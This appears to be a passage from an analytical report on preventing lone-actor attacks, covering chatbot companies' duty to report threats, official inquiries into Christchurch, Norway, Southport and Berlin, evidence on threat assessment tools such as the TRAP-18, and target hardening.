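Suppose a company's reviewers look at 10,000 accounts with violent content in a year, and ten of the users will go on to attack someone. Under a strict rule, the company reports 100 accounts, including two of the ten attackers. Under a looser rule, it reports 5,000, including eight of them. The looser rule flags six more attackers but adds 4,900 reports, about 817 for each additional attacker. Whether that is justified depends on what the police do with a report. It is much easier to justify 4,900 quick checks of whether someone has weapons or a history of threats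 than 4,900 armed visits.

Privacy is a deeper problem, because people tell chatbots things they would tell nobody else. A duty to report threats encourages companies to monitor more conversations and keep them longer. Users who know this, including some in distress who were never going to hurt anyone, may stop confiding in a chatbot or switch to one that nobody monitors.

Outsiders can judge these trade-offs only if they can see what a company knew and how it decided, and OpenAI is contesting an investigation by British Columbia's information and privacy commissioner into aspects of the shooting. Holliday's *OpenAI asks court to quash B.C. privacy commissioner’s Tumbler Ridge investigation* (2026) reports that the company asked the province's Supreme Court in October to quash the investigation. CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)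 reports that the dispute also covers an order to produce documents. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that the province's chief coroner has separately ordered an inquest that will examine the role of AI.

Even a well-designed duty would reach only companies that can see their users' conversations. Many capable AI models are free to download, and when people run one on their own computers, no company sees their questions.

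## Official inquiries: warnings that led nowhere

In the Tumbler Ridge case, a company had a warning that never reached the police. Before some other attacks, the authorities had warnings of their own, and investigators have since traced what happened to those warnings. New Zealand's agencies knew almost nothing about Brenton Tarrant before he attacked two mosques in Christchurch in 2019, but Norway's security service had Anders Breivik's name on a list before his attacks. British police, schools and social workers had been dealing with Axel Rudakubana's violence for almost five years when he attacked a dance class in Southport. Ten weeks before a man attacked Berlin's Pride celebration in July 2026, a German court had convicted him of a terrorism offense.

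### Christchurch: almost nothing to notice

Tarrant moved from Australia to New Zealand in August 2017 and lived alone in Dunedin while he prepared. The Royal Commission of Inquiry into the attack, which reported in 2020, reviewed what each public agency had known about him. Border officials had records of his travel, the police had given him a firearms license, and a hospital had treated him in 2018 after a shooting accident at home. None of this indicated that he was planning an attack. The first clear warning was the manifesto he emailed to politicians and journalists minutes before he opened fire. The commission concluded that the agencies could have detected his plans only by chance.

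New Zealand had concentrated its counterterrorism resources almost entirely on Islamist extremism without properly assessing other threats. The commission called this inappropriate but did not think it was why the agencies missed Tarrant. These findings are compatible because he belonged to no group in New Zealand, and his links to the far right were mainly donations to organizations abroad and comments online. An intelligence service that watched the far right closely might have come across him, but only as one sympathizer among many.

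The clearest lapse was in how police vetted Tarrant for a firearms license. They were supposed to speak to referees who knew him well, but they accepted a friend who knew him largely through online gaming, and that friend's parent. A stricter check might have delayed him or kept him from buying guns legally, even though nobody suspected him of terrorism.

### Norway: a name on a customs list

Norwegian authorities came slightly closer to noticing Breivik. In 2010 Norway's customs service took part in an international project to track sales of chemicals that can be used in explosives. It received the names of about 40 people and companies that had bought from a Polish online shop, including Breivik, and passed them to the Police Security Service (PST) that December. His purchase was tiny, and PST did not act on the list for months.

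The 22 July Commission, which reported in 2012, thought PST could have become aware of Breivik before the attacks if it had worked better and looked more widely. But it found no grounds for saying that PST could and should have stopped him. That caution seems right, because an officer who looked him up would have found a man who had made one small purchase and legally owned guns, as many Norwegians do.

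The commission was much harsher about measures that did not require knowing the attacker's identity. A 2004 security review had recommended closing the street beside the main government building to traffic. The street was still open in 2011, when Breivik parked his bomb there and killed eight people. The commission concluded that security measures the authorities had already approved could have prevented the bombing.

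The police also lost a chance to catch him afterwards. About ten minutes after the explosion, a passerby phoned in the registration number of a van that an armed man had driven away. The note with the number lay on a desk for some 20 minutes before anyone acted on it. Breivik drove on to Utøya, where he killed 69 people. The commission attributed the authorities' failures less to a shortage of resources than to poor leadership, poor coordination and a habit of not carrying out their decisions.

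### Southport: three referrals to Prevent

Prevent is Britain's program for steering people away from terrorism before they commit a crime. Teachers, doctors and others refer people who worry them, and specially trained police officers assess the referrals. The more serious cases go to a Channel panel, where local agencies work out a plan of support, which the person can refuse.

Rudakubana's case never reached a panel. The Southport Inquiry's *Phase 1 report* (2026), by the retired judge Adrian Fulford, follows his case from 2019, when he was 13. That October he told a children's helpline that he wanted to kill a pupil who he thought had bullied him. He admitted to the police that he had taken a knife to school about ten times, and the school expelled him. He said he had taken the knife "to use it" when the deputy head of the Acorns School, a unit for excluded pupils, asked him why on his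 first day there.

The Acorns School made all three referrals. The first, on December 5, 2019, mentioned the knife and Rudakubana's searches for violent material online. Six days later he took a taxi to his old school with a hockey stick and a kitchen knife. He could not get to the boy he meant to attack, so he hit another pupil with the stick. Fulford calls this a watershed, because after it there could be no doubt that Rudakubana wanted to seriously harm someone. A youth court gave him a ten-month order supervised by the youth justice service. Prevent officers found no terrorism concern, noted that other agencies were supporting him, and closed the first referral in January 2020.

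The second referral, in February 2021, was about Instagram posts praising Colonel Gaddafi's rule in Libya. The third came in April, after he looked at material about an attack at London Bridge and joined in discussions about the IRA and MI5. Officers closed each within about two weeks.

The last two referrals are weak on their own. Many teenagers have odd views about Gaddafi, but few of them have also gone to a school armed and looking for someone to kill. Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood told Parliament in *The Southport Inquiry* that officers had considered the referrals individually when they should have seen a cumulative risk. The inquiry found that all three referrals should have gone to a Channel panel, given what the police ought to have known at the time.

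### The bus, and nobody in charge

On March 17, 2022, Rudakubana, then 15, went missing from home. The police found him on a bus with a kitchen knife. He told them he had wanted to stab someone so that his social media accounts would be deleted, and he mentioned making poison. The two officers were still in their probationary period and knew very little about his history. They took him home and, as IBTimes UK reports, told his parents to hide the knives.

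By then he had downloaded an al-Qaeda manual and bought seeds containing the poison ricin. Fulford thinks that officers with even a rough idea of his history would have arrested him and very probably searched the house. Lancashire Constabulary has accepted that it had an opportunity to arrest him, according to Police Professional's *‘Fundamental failure’ by police and agencies to assess risk*.

The officers knew so little partly because nobody was responsible for combining the information that different agencies held. Witnesses gave the inquiry no consistent answer when asked who had been in charge of the risk Rudakubana posed. Only the youth justice service accepted any responsibility for it, and only for the period of the court order. Lancashire police assumed that Prevent would take the lead once it had a referral, while Prevent closed the first referral partly because other agencies were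 involved. A specialist mental health service for young offenders closed his case in March 2020 without a structured assessment of his risk to others. Social workers repeatedly moved him down to a voluntary family support service, which repeatedly closed the case. Fulford calls this an "inappropriate merry-go-round" and considers the failure to take responsibility the most important conclusion of the first phase.

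Most of these services were set up to protect children from harm, so they considered what might happen to Rudakubana more often than what he might do to others. Many staff also attributed his violence to his autism, which doctors did not formally diagnose until the end of 2020. Fulford rejects any general link between autism and violence, but finds that in this case his autism made an existing obsession worse and that staff treated it as an excuse.

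When he changed schools in March 2022, the Acorns School sent his new school a full child protection file, but nobody there opened it until after the attack. In February 2024, a mental health worker reviewing his file recorded his risk to others as "none".

### What his parents knew

Rudakubana's parents were the bystanders who knew most. On July 22, 2024, a week before the attack, he booked a taxi to his old school and got in with a rucksack. His father, who believed it held a knife, begged the driver not to take him. At home, his parents found some of the weapons and other items he had collected. He warned his father that there would be consequences if he got in the way again. His parents told no one in authority. The next day the mental health service formally closed his case.

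The inquiry found that Rudakubana's parents had kept quiet to stop him from being taken into care or custody. Such reluctance is understandable in a family that has heard only extreme talk, but his parents had much stronger evidence. He had weapons, a record of violence and a target, and he had just tried to set out for it.

Fulford concluded that the attack "could have been and should have been prevented", as quoted in Doughty Street Chambers' *Southport Inquiry Phase One Report*. He gave separate reasons for this, and they are not equally convincing. If the attacker's parents had reported what they knew in the last week, the police would almost certainly have detained him, and he could not have attacked on July 29.

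To prevent the attack, an arrest in March 2022 would have had to change what happened 28 months later. If, hypothetically, the arrest had an 80 percent chance of leading to a search, the search had a 90 percent chance of finding the seeds or the manual, and what followed had a 70 percent chance of keeping him from attacking for that long, the chance of preventing the attack would have been 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 50 percent. Fulford wrote that the attack would "probably not" have occurred, and he asked readers not to view that conclusion in isolation. He is more confident that it would not have happened if proper arrangements had existed from December 2019, because the authorities would have had many chances instead of one.

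### Violence without a clear ideology

Prevent exists to stop terrorism, but Rudakubana supported no identifiable cause. His interests included school shootings, Gaddafi and the Taliban. Mahmood said that officers considered Rudakubana unsuitable for Channel because he had no fixed ideology. This went against the guidance at the time, although the thresholds were unclear and officers applied them inconsistently. *The Prevent Counter-Terrorism Strategy After Southport* reports that the Plymouth attacker was also proposed for referral before the 2021 murders and judged not to be a terrorism risk.

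Other systems did not fit him much better. Britain has arrangements for supervising dangerous offenders in the community, but in practice they were unlikely to take a child with his record. Child protection law deals mainly with harm to the child.

British law defines an attack as terrorism only if it is meant to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause, and prosecutors found no evidence of such an aim in the Southport attack. Rudakubana's al-Qaeda manual does not prove one, because a person can want instructions for killing without sharing al-Qaeda's beliefs. By the usual definition, he was a lone attacker but not a lone-actor terrorist, though Ebbrecht's wider category of grievance-fueled violence could include him. The distinction matters less for prevention, since the knife, the threats and the earlier attack would have been just as alarming with or without a manifesto.

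It made a large difference to what the police could have charged him with. Someone who prepares a terrorist attack commits a crime long before carrying it out. People who plan a massacre without a terrorist motive can be guilty of conspiracy, which requires at least two people. Someone who plans one alone commits no equivalent offense until the preparations amount to an attempt, although having the weapons may be illegal. English criminal law therefore had some of the same bias toward groups as the intelligence systems. In April 2026 Mahmood promised a new offense to close the gap, as Jonathan Hall, the reviewer of terrorism legislation, had recommended.

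### What Britain has changed

The inquiry made 67 recommendations. In the first three, it left the largest questions to a second phase, which is due to produce its final recommendations in spring 2027. These are which agency should be in charge of dangerous young people, whether all services should use the same risk assessment tool, and whether the state should be able to restrict or monitor a dangerous child's internet use. As Exchange Chambers' *David Temkin KC, Sara Sutherland and David Illingworth continue to represent families* explains, the second phase deals with what officials call violence-fixated individuals, meaning people at risk of extreme violence whose main motive is not ideological. The UK government's formal response to the first phase covers areas from weapons and policing to healthcare and schools.

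Prevent had already changed. The Home Office's *Response to Lord Anderson’s ‘Lessons for Prevent’ report* (2026) accepts every recommendation of a separate review by David Anderson. Officers have used a new assessment framework since September 2024, and only a senior officer can now approve closing the case of someone referred more than once. Under guidance published in February 2026, a clear ideology "is not mandatory" for a referral. The Home Office is also testing ways to find people at risk online.

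The rule on repeat referrals addresses one of the mistakes in the Southport case at little cost. Finding a service for people like Rudakubana is harder. Nine local authorities have tried monthly meetings to make sure that people who leave Prevent but may still be violent reach another service. These meetings covered about 50 cases in a year, while Prevent has received an average of about 6,600 referrals a year since 2015.

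A single responsible agency would make it clear whom to blame, which may be a good reason to create one. But Lancashire police already thought Prevent was responsible, and this made them less inclined to act themselves. A new agency could have the same effect if the others just refer cases to it. Fulford seems aware of this, since he wants agencies to learn to manage risk themselves and not only refer it on.

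People whose cases reach a Channel panel can still go on to carry out attacks. Ali Harbi Ali, who murdered the member of Parliament David Amess in 2021, had gone through Channel as a teenager. His case was closed after one session with a mentor, more than six years before the murder.

### Berlin: convicted, ranked high-risk and free

On July 25, 2026, Abdul Ballout, a 21-year-old German citizen, allegedly drove a van into crowds near Berlin's Pride celebration, killing a woman and injuring about 30 people. Police shot him dead within days. Prosecutors say he had pledged allegiance to Islamic State, according to Long War Journal's *Suspect in deadly Berlin Pride attack pledged allegiance to Islamic State* (2026).

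The intelligence services had already known about Ballout for several years, according to Euronews' *Berlin Pride attack sparks fresh questions over EU intelligence sharing* (2026). AK Polis' *Shtuni und Stockhammer im CTC Sentinel über das staatliche Systemversagen* (2026) summarizes a reconstruction of the case by the terrorism researchers Adrian Shtuni and Nicolas Stockhammer, which appeared in the October issue of *CTC Sentinel*, a journal published at the US military academy West Point. In May 2025 Ballout flew to Mauritania, hoping to join Islamic State's branch in the Sahel, and was sent back. Within days he left for Lebanon on the way to Syria. Lebanon jailed him and in November returned him to Germany, where police arrested him on arrival.

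On May 12, 2026, a Berlin youth court convicted him of preparing a serious act of violence and spreading Islamic State propaganda. It sentenced him to 22 months but put off for six months the decision on whether he had to serve them, and he left court free. He was supposed to attend 26 sessions of a deradicalization program. Over the next ten weeks he went to two introductory interviews. A third, to decide whether the program would take him, was due on the Monday after the attack. The organization running the program told DW that its staff had already judged him unfit for it days before (*Was the Berlin Pride attack inevitable?*, 2026).

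The police had ranked Ballout as high-risk. Shtuni and Stockhammer argue that the court, the program and the surveillance were all inadequate for that level of risk. They add that German courts give jihadists lighter sentences than courts in Belgium, Britain or France, and that before several other attacks in Germany since 2016, authorities also recognized the danger but responded too weakly. Their article is weaker evidence than a public inquiry because it relies on media reports about investigation files and court papers that officials have not confirmed.

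The argument about the sentence is still strong. If the court had made Ballout serve his 22 months, counted from his arrest in November 2025, the sentence would have run until September 2027. He would probably have been in prison on the day of the Pride celebration, even with some chance of early release. But prison might only have delayed an attack, and the court presumably hoped that a 20-year-old would be less dangerous in the long run if he gave up his beliefs.

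Surveillance was the alternative to prison. The Soufan Center (2026), a research organization, cites a report that the authorities had tapped Ballout's phone but did not have him under "comprehensive surveillance". A tap records what someone says to other people, so it may reveal nothing about a plan to hire a van and drive it into a crowd. Physical surveillance might have caught him, but it is very expensive, because if watching one person around the clock takes 25 officers, watching 400 people takes 10,000.

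### Where the authorities lost people they knew

Ballout apparently carried out the attack alone, but Shtuni and Stockhammer describe his years of contact with an Islamist preacher whom Berlin police regarded as his mentor. Mapping that preacher's contacts could have led investigators to Ballout, but it would not have helped them with the harder problem of deciding what to do about him.

In Southport, too, nobody had to intercept a message to learn that Rudakubana was dangerous, because he had told a helpline, the police and a teacher. Investigators missed what was on his devices, but they could have found it by searching the house after an arrest. Officers misjudged him, and no agency was responsible for correcting the mistake. In Berlin the police judged the danger correctly, but the court did not keep the attacker in custody and the police did not watch him closely enough. Even in Norway,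 where PST knew far less, the first obstacle was that nobody worked through a list PST already had.

This pattern applies only to attackers the authorities had already noticed, which excludes Tarrant. It is also little evidence of how common such failures are, since governments tend to set up inquiries when they suspect that something went wrong. Only about a quarter of the 55 lone actors that Schuurman and colleagues studied were already terrorism suspects, so better handling of known suspects would not have helped stop most of them.

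### Hindsight, and the cases that came to nothing

People who know how a story ended tend to think the ending was easier to foresee than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975 by giving volunteers accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some of them an outcome, which was not always the true one. These volunteers rated that outcome as more likely than did people who had not been told it, and they changed their minds about which facts were relevant. Most did not notice that knowing the outcome had influenced them.

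An inquiry is exposed to the same bias because it starts from the attack and works back through one person's file, where the remark about Gaddafi now looks sinister. This makes an inquiry more likely to assign blame. The Royal Commission's finding on Tarrant is therefore more credible, since it knew what he had done and still found almost nothing that should have alerted the authorities.

Some people gave the same warnings before the attacks, so hindsight cannot explain their concern. In December 2019, a week before the hockey stick attack, the Acorns School wrote to the police that Rudakubana might "fall through the cracks" and that there was "potential for a serious incident". Before the Pride attack, the Berlin prosecutors appealed against Ballout's sentence as too lenient. Norwegian officials had wanted the street closed since 2004. In hindsight, though, these warnings may seem to stand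 out more than they did at the time from all the others that officials received and that came to nothing.

According to figures published by Prevent, police have assessed more than 66,000 referrals since 2015. Channel panels considered over 12,850 cases, and more than 5,700 people accepted support. Suppose that 20 of the referrals concerned people who would go on to kill. An officer who closed every file unread would then miss a future killer in only about one file in 3,300.

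But Rudakubana was not a typical referral. Suppose that in 5 percent of cases the person has already attacked someone or carried a weapon intending to use it, and that 15 of the 20 future killers are in that group. One in 220 of its members would then kill. The group would produce about 330 cases a year, few enough to follow each one properly. These figures are invented, but they show why the violence of late 2019 should have counted for much more than the later referrals. Even so, regular visits and an occasional search might be reasonable for 220 people of whom one will kill, but locking them all up would not be.

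In France, 13 percent of former Islamist terrorism convicts later received another prison sentence for terrorism-related offenses, according to *Berlin attack highlights persistent Islamist threat* by ACLED, an organization that monitors political violence. Such offenses need not involve violence, so the share who attack someone must be lower. The risk is still far higher than among people referred to Prevent, which supports the view that Ballout needed closer control than he got. But most people with a record like his will not be convicted of terrorism again, including many whom courts release early.

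The Police Foundation's *The Southport Inquiry* notes that views differ on whether the Southport case was unique. The answer affects what the inquiry's second phase should recommend. If only a few dozen young people in Britain have a similar history of planned violence, one agency could know them all by name. If there are thousands, that agency will also have to close most of its files, and some of those decisions will look indefensible afterwards.

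## Tests of threat assessment tools

An agency that has to close most of its files usually chooses which to keep open using behavioral threat assessment. According to the *Threat assessment directory* (2024) from NCITE, an American counterterrorism research center, the US Secret Service developed this method to prevent assassinations, and schools, workplaces and universities later adopted it.

### From a report to a plan

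At Britain's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre (FTAC), police officers and National Health Service staff have worked together since 2006 to assess people who harass or threaten the royal family, members of Parliament and other prominent figures. Many of these people are fixated, meaning that they are irrationally preoccupied with a person, place or cause. Farnham (2026), a psychiatrist who has worked at FTAC since it opened, described its procedure in a statement to a public inquiry.

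A case begins when a letter or an unexpected visit worries someone such as a protection officer, who checks it against a list of criteria and refers it to FTAC. A forensic nurse and a detective consider together what the behavior probably means, what the person wants and whether they seem ill, and the police search their databases. If the case doesn't meet FTAC's criteria, they record the name and their reasons and take no further action. Otherwise they rate the case as low, moderate or high concern and decide whether to contact the person's doctor or local mental health team.

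For more worrying cases, staff draw up a plan, which usually involves finding a local service to take long-term responsibility. FTAC does not detain or treat anyone itself. The team discusses open cases every week, and a senior psychiatrist or psychologist must approve closing one. Other threat assessment teams may interview the person and their relatives, arrange for someone to remove weapons from the home, or ask the police to make an arrest.

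### The 18 items of the TRAP-18

Many teams use a written tool to structure their judgment. Researchers have tested the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18) more than any other tool for assessing terrorists. The forensic psychologist J. Reid Meloy designed it for use with any ideology. *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism* (Guldimann and Meloy, 2020) describes its 18 items. A trained rater marks each item as present or absent if there is enough evidence to tell. Eight are "proximal warning behaviors", which suggest that an attack may be getting closer.

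| Warning behavior | What the rater looks for |
|---|---|
| Pathway | Research, planning or preparation for an attack |
| Fixation | A growing preoccupation with a person or cause, while work and social life get worse |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior or the agent of a cause, or identifying with past attackers |
| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, unrelated to the planned attack, often to test oneself |
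| Energy burst | More frequent or varied activity related to the target, usually in the last weeks, days or hours |
| Leakage | Telling a third party about an intention to attack |
| Last resort | Signs that the person feels compelled to use violence, and soon |
| Directly communicated threat | A threat to the target or the police beforehand |

The other ten items are "distal characteristics", which usually appear earlier. They are a personal grievance combined with moral outrage, an ideology that justifies violence, rejection by a group the person wanted to join, dependence on an online community, a serious setback at work, increasingly rigid and contemptuous thinking, lack of a lasting intimate relationship, mental disorder, creativity in planning, and a history of criminal violence. Breivik's failure to fit into any far-right group is an example of rejection by a group.

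The TRAP-18 has no cutoff score. Guldimann and Meloy compare its use to a weather service that issues storm watches and storm warnings. If a person shows several distal characteristics but no warning behavior, the team should monitor the person and review the case regularly. A single warning behavior is enough for active management, such as interviewing the person, talking to relatives, checking records and perhaps arranging treatment. As an exception, they say that someone who combines a grievance, an ideology and hardening attitudes probably needs active management even without a known warning behavior.

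### How closely raters agree

A tool is of little use if two people assessing the same case reach different answers. Researchers measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. For the TRAP-18, two expert raters reached an average kappa of 0.90 on 22 European terrorists, and two other raters reached 0.76 on 58 Americans.

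These raters were researchers working from written material. Brouillette‐Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*, reviewed 20 studies of six tools and found only two tests under conditions close to everyday use, and neither was of the TRAP-18. Agreement between two experienced researchers using the ERG22+, a British tool for extremist offenders, was 0.93, but it fell to 0.47 and 0.59 when 33 trained practitioners used the tool on two cases. Eight practitioners using a German tool for Islamist cases averaged 0.80, so poor agreement in the field isn't inevitable.

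Missing information is another problem. One team tried to rate 77 lone-actor terrorists on the TRAP-18 from public sources and had to leave about half the items blank in the average case. Nearly all the research on the TRAP-18 relies on such sources. Police may have better records, but they have to decide before they know how the case ends.

### Attackers and people who did not attack

Meloy and Paul Gill applied the TRAP-18 to 111 lone-actor terrorists and found that at least 77 percent showed each of the warning behaviors of pathway, fixation, identification and leakage. The items therefore describe attackers well, but the sample, like most offender databases, had no comparison group of people who never planned an attack.

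A study of American "sovereign citizens", who reject the government's authority, compared 30 who had committed violent or dangerous acts with 28 who had committed nonviolent crimes. Pathway, identification, leakage and last resort were all more common in the violent group. The number of items present correctly classified 76 percent of the 58 people, compared with 52 percent if all of them had been called violent.

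Another study compared 33 North American attackers with 23 people of concern whom the authorities had managed without an attack. Pathway, identification, energy burst and last resort were more common among the attackers, but direct threats were less common. Leakage did not distinguish the two groups, possibly because people often come to the authorities' notice by saying something alarming, so it may be common in both. The comparison is also imperfect because some of the 23 might have attacked if nobody had intervened.

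Pathway separates attackers from other people partly by definition, since nobody can carry out a planned attack without planning it. A team needs to know how often it can find the planning in time. Meloy and Gill found evidence of pathway in 93 percent of the plots the police had stopped and 72 percent of the completed attacks. The successful attackers may have hidden their preparations better, or the police may have looked harder at the people whose plots they stopped.

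Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues combined four studies that compared people's total TRAP-18 scores with whether they had committed extremist violence. A correlation of 0 would mean the score had no relation to violence, and 1 would mean a perfect relation.

| People studied | Number | Correlation with violence |
|---|---|---|
| Islamist attackers and other convicts in Germany | 80 | 0.64 |
| American sovereign citizens | 58 | 0.65 |
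| Homeless people with severe mental illness in Spain | 44 | 0.82 |
| North American attackers and managed people of concern | 56 | 0.21 |
| All four combined | 238 | 0.62 |

The combined figure is suspiciously high, since well-established tools for predicting violence or repeat offending reach only about 0.3 to 0.5. The Spanish result depends on two people who had committed extremist violence. In the North American sample, several individual items distinguished the attackers but the total score hardly did, which is a reason not to treat the TRAP-18 as a simple count.

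In all four studies, the researchers rated the cases after the outcome had happened, so hindsight may have influenced the ratings. Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues found no study of any extremism tool that rated people first and then waited to see what they did. They also found none that reported how many harmless people the TRAP-18 would flag, or that tested the overall judgments professionals reach after using a tool. Meloy is an author of most of the TRAP-18 studies and may earn royalties from the tool, and in other fields developers tend to report better results for their tools than independent researchers do.

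A forward-looking test would be hard to run because attacks are rare and because teams try to stop the people they rate as most dangerous, so a team that succeeds will make its own ratings look wrong. Researchers can get around part of the problem by studying something more common than violence. *Threats to public figures and association with approach* gathered data on open cases as they developed, from an original sample of 140, and used attempts to approach the public figure as a stand-in for violence. Nobody has done much of this for terrorism. Amman, Kupper and Meloy (2026), in *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, count 31 further studies of the TRAP-18 and its warning behaviors since the end of 2021, but list truly forward-looking studies among the gaps in the research.

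### The Tree of Life attack

Robert Bowers killed 11 people at the Tree of Life synagogue in Pittsburgh on October 27, 2018. He believed that Jews were working to replace white people with immigrants. Amman and colleagues rated him using court records and his online posts, and marked 13 of the 18 items (72 percent) as present. Six were warning behaviors, including pathway, identification, energy burst and last resort, which professionals regard as signs of high or imminent risk when all four occur together.

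Hardly anyone could have seen most of this evidence before the attack. Bowers lived alone, had no close friends and kept his plans to himself. The only leakage was a message he posted about a minute before the attack. The rating for last resort is based on that message and on what he shouted during the shooting. Some of the evidence that he saw himself as a soldier comes from what he said in custody.

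Bowers's fixation was visible. He had posted 627 times that year on Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and much of what he wrote was antisemitic. Under the TRAP-18's rule, that one warning behavior would have justified active management. But the same rule might have covered many other Gab users, and the study doesn't compare him with any of them. Amman and colleagues think that a trained assessor who noticed Bowers would have looked more closely, which is plausible, but they also write that "nobody was looking at him."

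Some of the ratings also seem generous. The definition of fixation includes a decline in work or social life, but Amman and colleagues did not find one. They marked creativity as present partly because the attack was the deadliest on Jews in American history, which nobody could have known in advance.

A threat assessment team could not have done anything about Bowers until somebody brought him to its attention. Amman and colleagues accept this, and recommend physical security at likely targets to defend against attackers who remain unknown.

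### Ranking people who are already known

Critics object that attacks are so rare that almost everyone a tool identifies as dangerous will be harmless. The people who run threat assessment units largely agree. Farnham says false positives make it impossible to predict accurately which individual will commit serious violence. Barry-Walsh, James and Mullen (2020), in *Fixated Threat Assessment Centers*, call picking out future attackers a "hopeless task" and say the aim is to intervene in the group of people from which attackers come. Teams use the tools only to decide whom to deal with first among the people already reported to them.

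In the German study, a randomly chosen attacker would have a higher TRAP-18 score than another randomly chosen convict 88 percent of the time. Suppose a team has reports on 1,000 people, ten of whom will attack, and can manage only 100 of them closely. Choosing at random would include one of the ten on average. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a ranking as accurate as the one in the German study would put about six of them in the top 100. The HCR-20, a long-established tool for psychiatric patients, ranks pairs correctly about 70 percent of the time, which would put about three in the top 100. Either would be a big improvement on chance, but at least 94 of the 100 people would never have attacked anyone.

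A tool's usefulness also depends on how finely it ranks people. FTAC looks for fixation before it takes on a case, and fixation is also a warning behavior on the TRAP-18, so under the TRAP-18's rule nearly everyone FTAC deals with would need active management. FTAC's own ratings are more selective. Of the referrals it took on between January 2024 and September 2025, it rated 20 as high concern, 692 as moderate and 261 as low, according to the Metropolitan Police. People outside FTAC cannot tell whether it gave the high rating to the right cases.

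The harm from a false alarm depends on what the team does next. Someone wrongly flagged may welcome a conversation with a nurse, but Brouillette‐Alarie and colleagues warn that overestimating risk can lead to needless surveillance, stigma and longer sentences. They advise against basing important security decisions on these tools alone. They still recommend the tools as checklists, because many criminology studies show that structured assessments beat unaided judgment. A checklist might also make it harder for officers to judge each report in isolation, as Prevent officers did in the Southport case.

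Farnham is less sure about long checklists. He says staff in forensic hospitals can end up "doing the HCR-20" because a contract requires it, without using what they learn to manage the patient. At a 2022 conference of British forensic psychiatrists, more attendees voted to stop doing long risk assessments than to keep them.

### Mental illness as a stand-in for danger

Mental illness alone is a poor sign of danger, though assessors may treat it as one because mental disorder is one of the TRAP-18's items. In the study of people sentenced in England and Wales, 57 percent of lone attackers had a mental illness, neurodivergence or a personality disorder, compared with 10 percent of those who acted in groups, according to Police Professional. But millions of people with these conditions will never hurt anyone. James, Farnham and Wilson (2014), in *The Fixated Threat Assessment Centre*, point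 out that psychotic illness affects nearly 1 percent of the population, so it can't identify the very few who become assassins.

A diagnosis also gives little information about what a person's symptoms lead them to do. VOX-Pol's *The Eco-System of Extremist Violence As A New Lens* recommends looking at particular symptoms, such as a heightened sense of being under threat. Mental illness alone is not enough for FTAC to take on a case.

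Mental illness can be a better guide to what would help. James and colleagues report that after FTAC intervened in 100 cases, local services admitted 57 of the people to hospital and community teams took on another 26. *Liberty or life* reports that about half of the more than 700 people referred to New Zealand's version of FTAC had a psychotic illness, and that many had dropped out of treatment or never received any. Treatment may make such people safer and improve their lives even if none of them would have attacked anyone. It offers much less against a mentally healthy person committed to an ideology.

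### Whether managing cases prevents violence

A threat assessment team can judge a case correctly and still fail to change what the person does. Lewis, Marsden and colleagues (2024), in *Case management interventions seeking to counter radicalisation to violence*, looked for studies of whether case management works against violent extremism. They found 47 studies of how programs operate, but no sufficiently rigorous study of whether the programs reduce violence. Reviews of similar work on other kinds of violence found mixed results.

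The best evidence from FTAC is more encouraging. James and Farnham (2016), in *Outcome and Efficacy of Interventions by a Public Figure Threat Assessment and Management Unit*, followed 100 consecutive cases through police and health records and compared equal periods before and after FTAC intervened. Worrying messages, unwanted approaches and police call-outs all fell significantly in both the one-year and two-year comparisons.

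Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because people come to FTAC's attention when they are behaving unusually badly, and many would have calmed down without help. The study had no comparison group to show how many, and psychiatrists at FTAC wrote it. It is good evidence that people caused less trouble after FTAC intervened, but weaker evidence that the intervention was the reason.

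It also did not measure serious attacks, which are too rare to study in this way. Suppose one in 1,000 such people would commit a serious attack within two years, and good management halves the risk. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, a trial would need about 47,000 people who received help and 47,000 who did not. By comparison, FTAC has received referrals about roughly 12,500 people since 2012. Leaving dangerous people alone for the sake of a trial would also be indefensible. Researchers could instead compare areas that set up teams at different times, but they would still have too few attacks to study.

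FTAC could find out what happened to the people it assessed, but it has no accurate data on how many later committed crimes, killed themselves or were compulsorily admitted to hospital. Busby-McVey (2025), the police superintendent responsible for the unit, says that it handles too many cases to follow for life and that other police forces have no duty to keep it informed.

On May 31, 2021, Valdo Calocane traveled from Nottingham to Thames House, MI5's headquarters in London, and asked the police there to arrest him. A detective and a forensic social worker at the Fixated Threat Assessment Centre (FTAC) reviewed the report. They knew that a police record from the previous year described him as physically or mentally ill, but he had been pleasant and cooperative at Thames House, and they found no sign of fixation or threat. They recorded his name and took no further action. On June 13, 2023,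 he killed three people in Nottingham and seriously injured three others. According to the Nottingham Inquiry, he had paranoid schizophrenia.

FTAC seems to have followed its rules, which mainly cover threats to prominent people and protected places. But James and colleagues quote earlier research which found that mentally ill people who pursue public figures usually pose the greatest risk to their own relatives and neighbors. FTAC has since clarified its criteria and now routinely asks for police body-camera footage. Busby-McVey says none of these changes would have altered the decision about Calocane.

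## Before-and-after studies of hardening

Target hardening does not depend on knowing anything about the attacker, so it can work even against people whom nobody was watching, like Robert Bowers, or whom assessors had set aside, like Valdo Calocane. Steel posts stop a truck whether or not the driver has accomplices, a police record or a habit of making threats. For the same reason, hardening may also matter against AI agents that act alone.

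The main weakness of hardening is displacement, in which attackers shift from a protected target or method to a less protected one. If a driver blocked by posts on one street attacks people on the next street instead, the city has spent money without preventing deaths.

### Choosing between targets

Researchers usually treat displacement as a choice. In the model that Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, use, a crime is more likely when:

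p × B > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the offender's estimate of the chance of success, B is the benefit of succeeding, and C is the penalty for failing, such as prison. Hardening lowers p.

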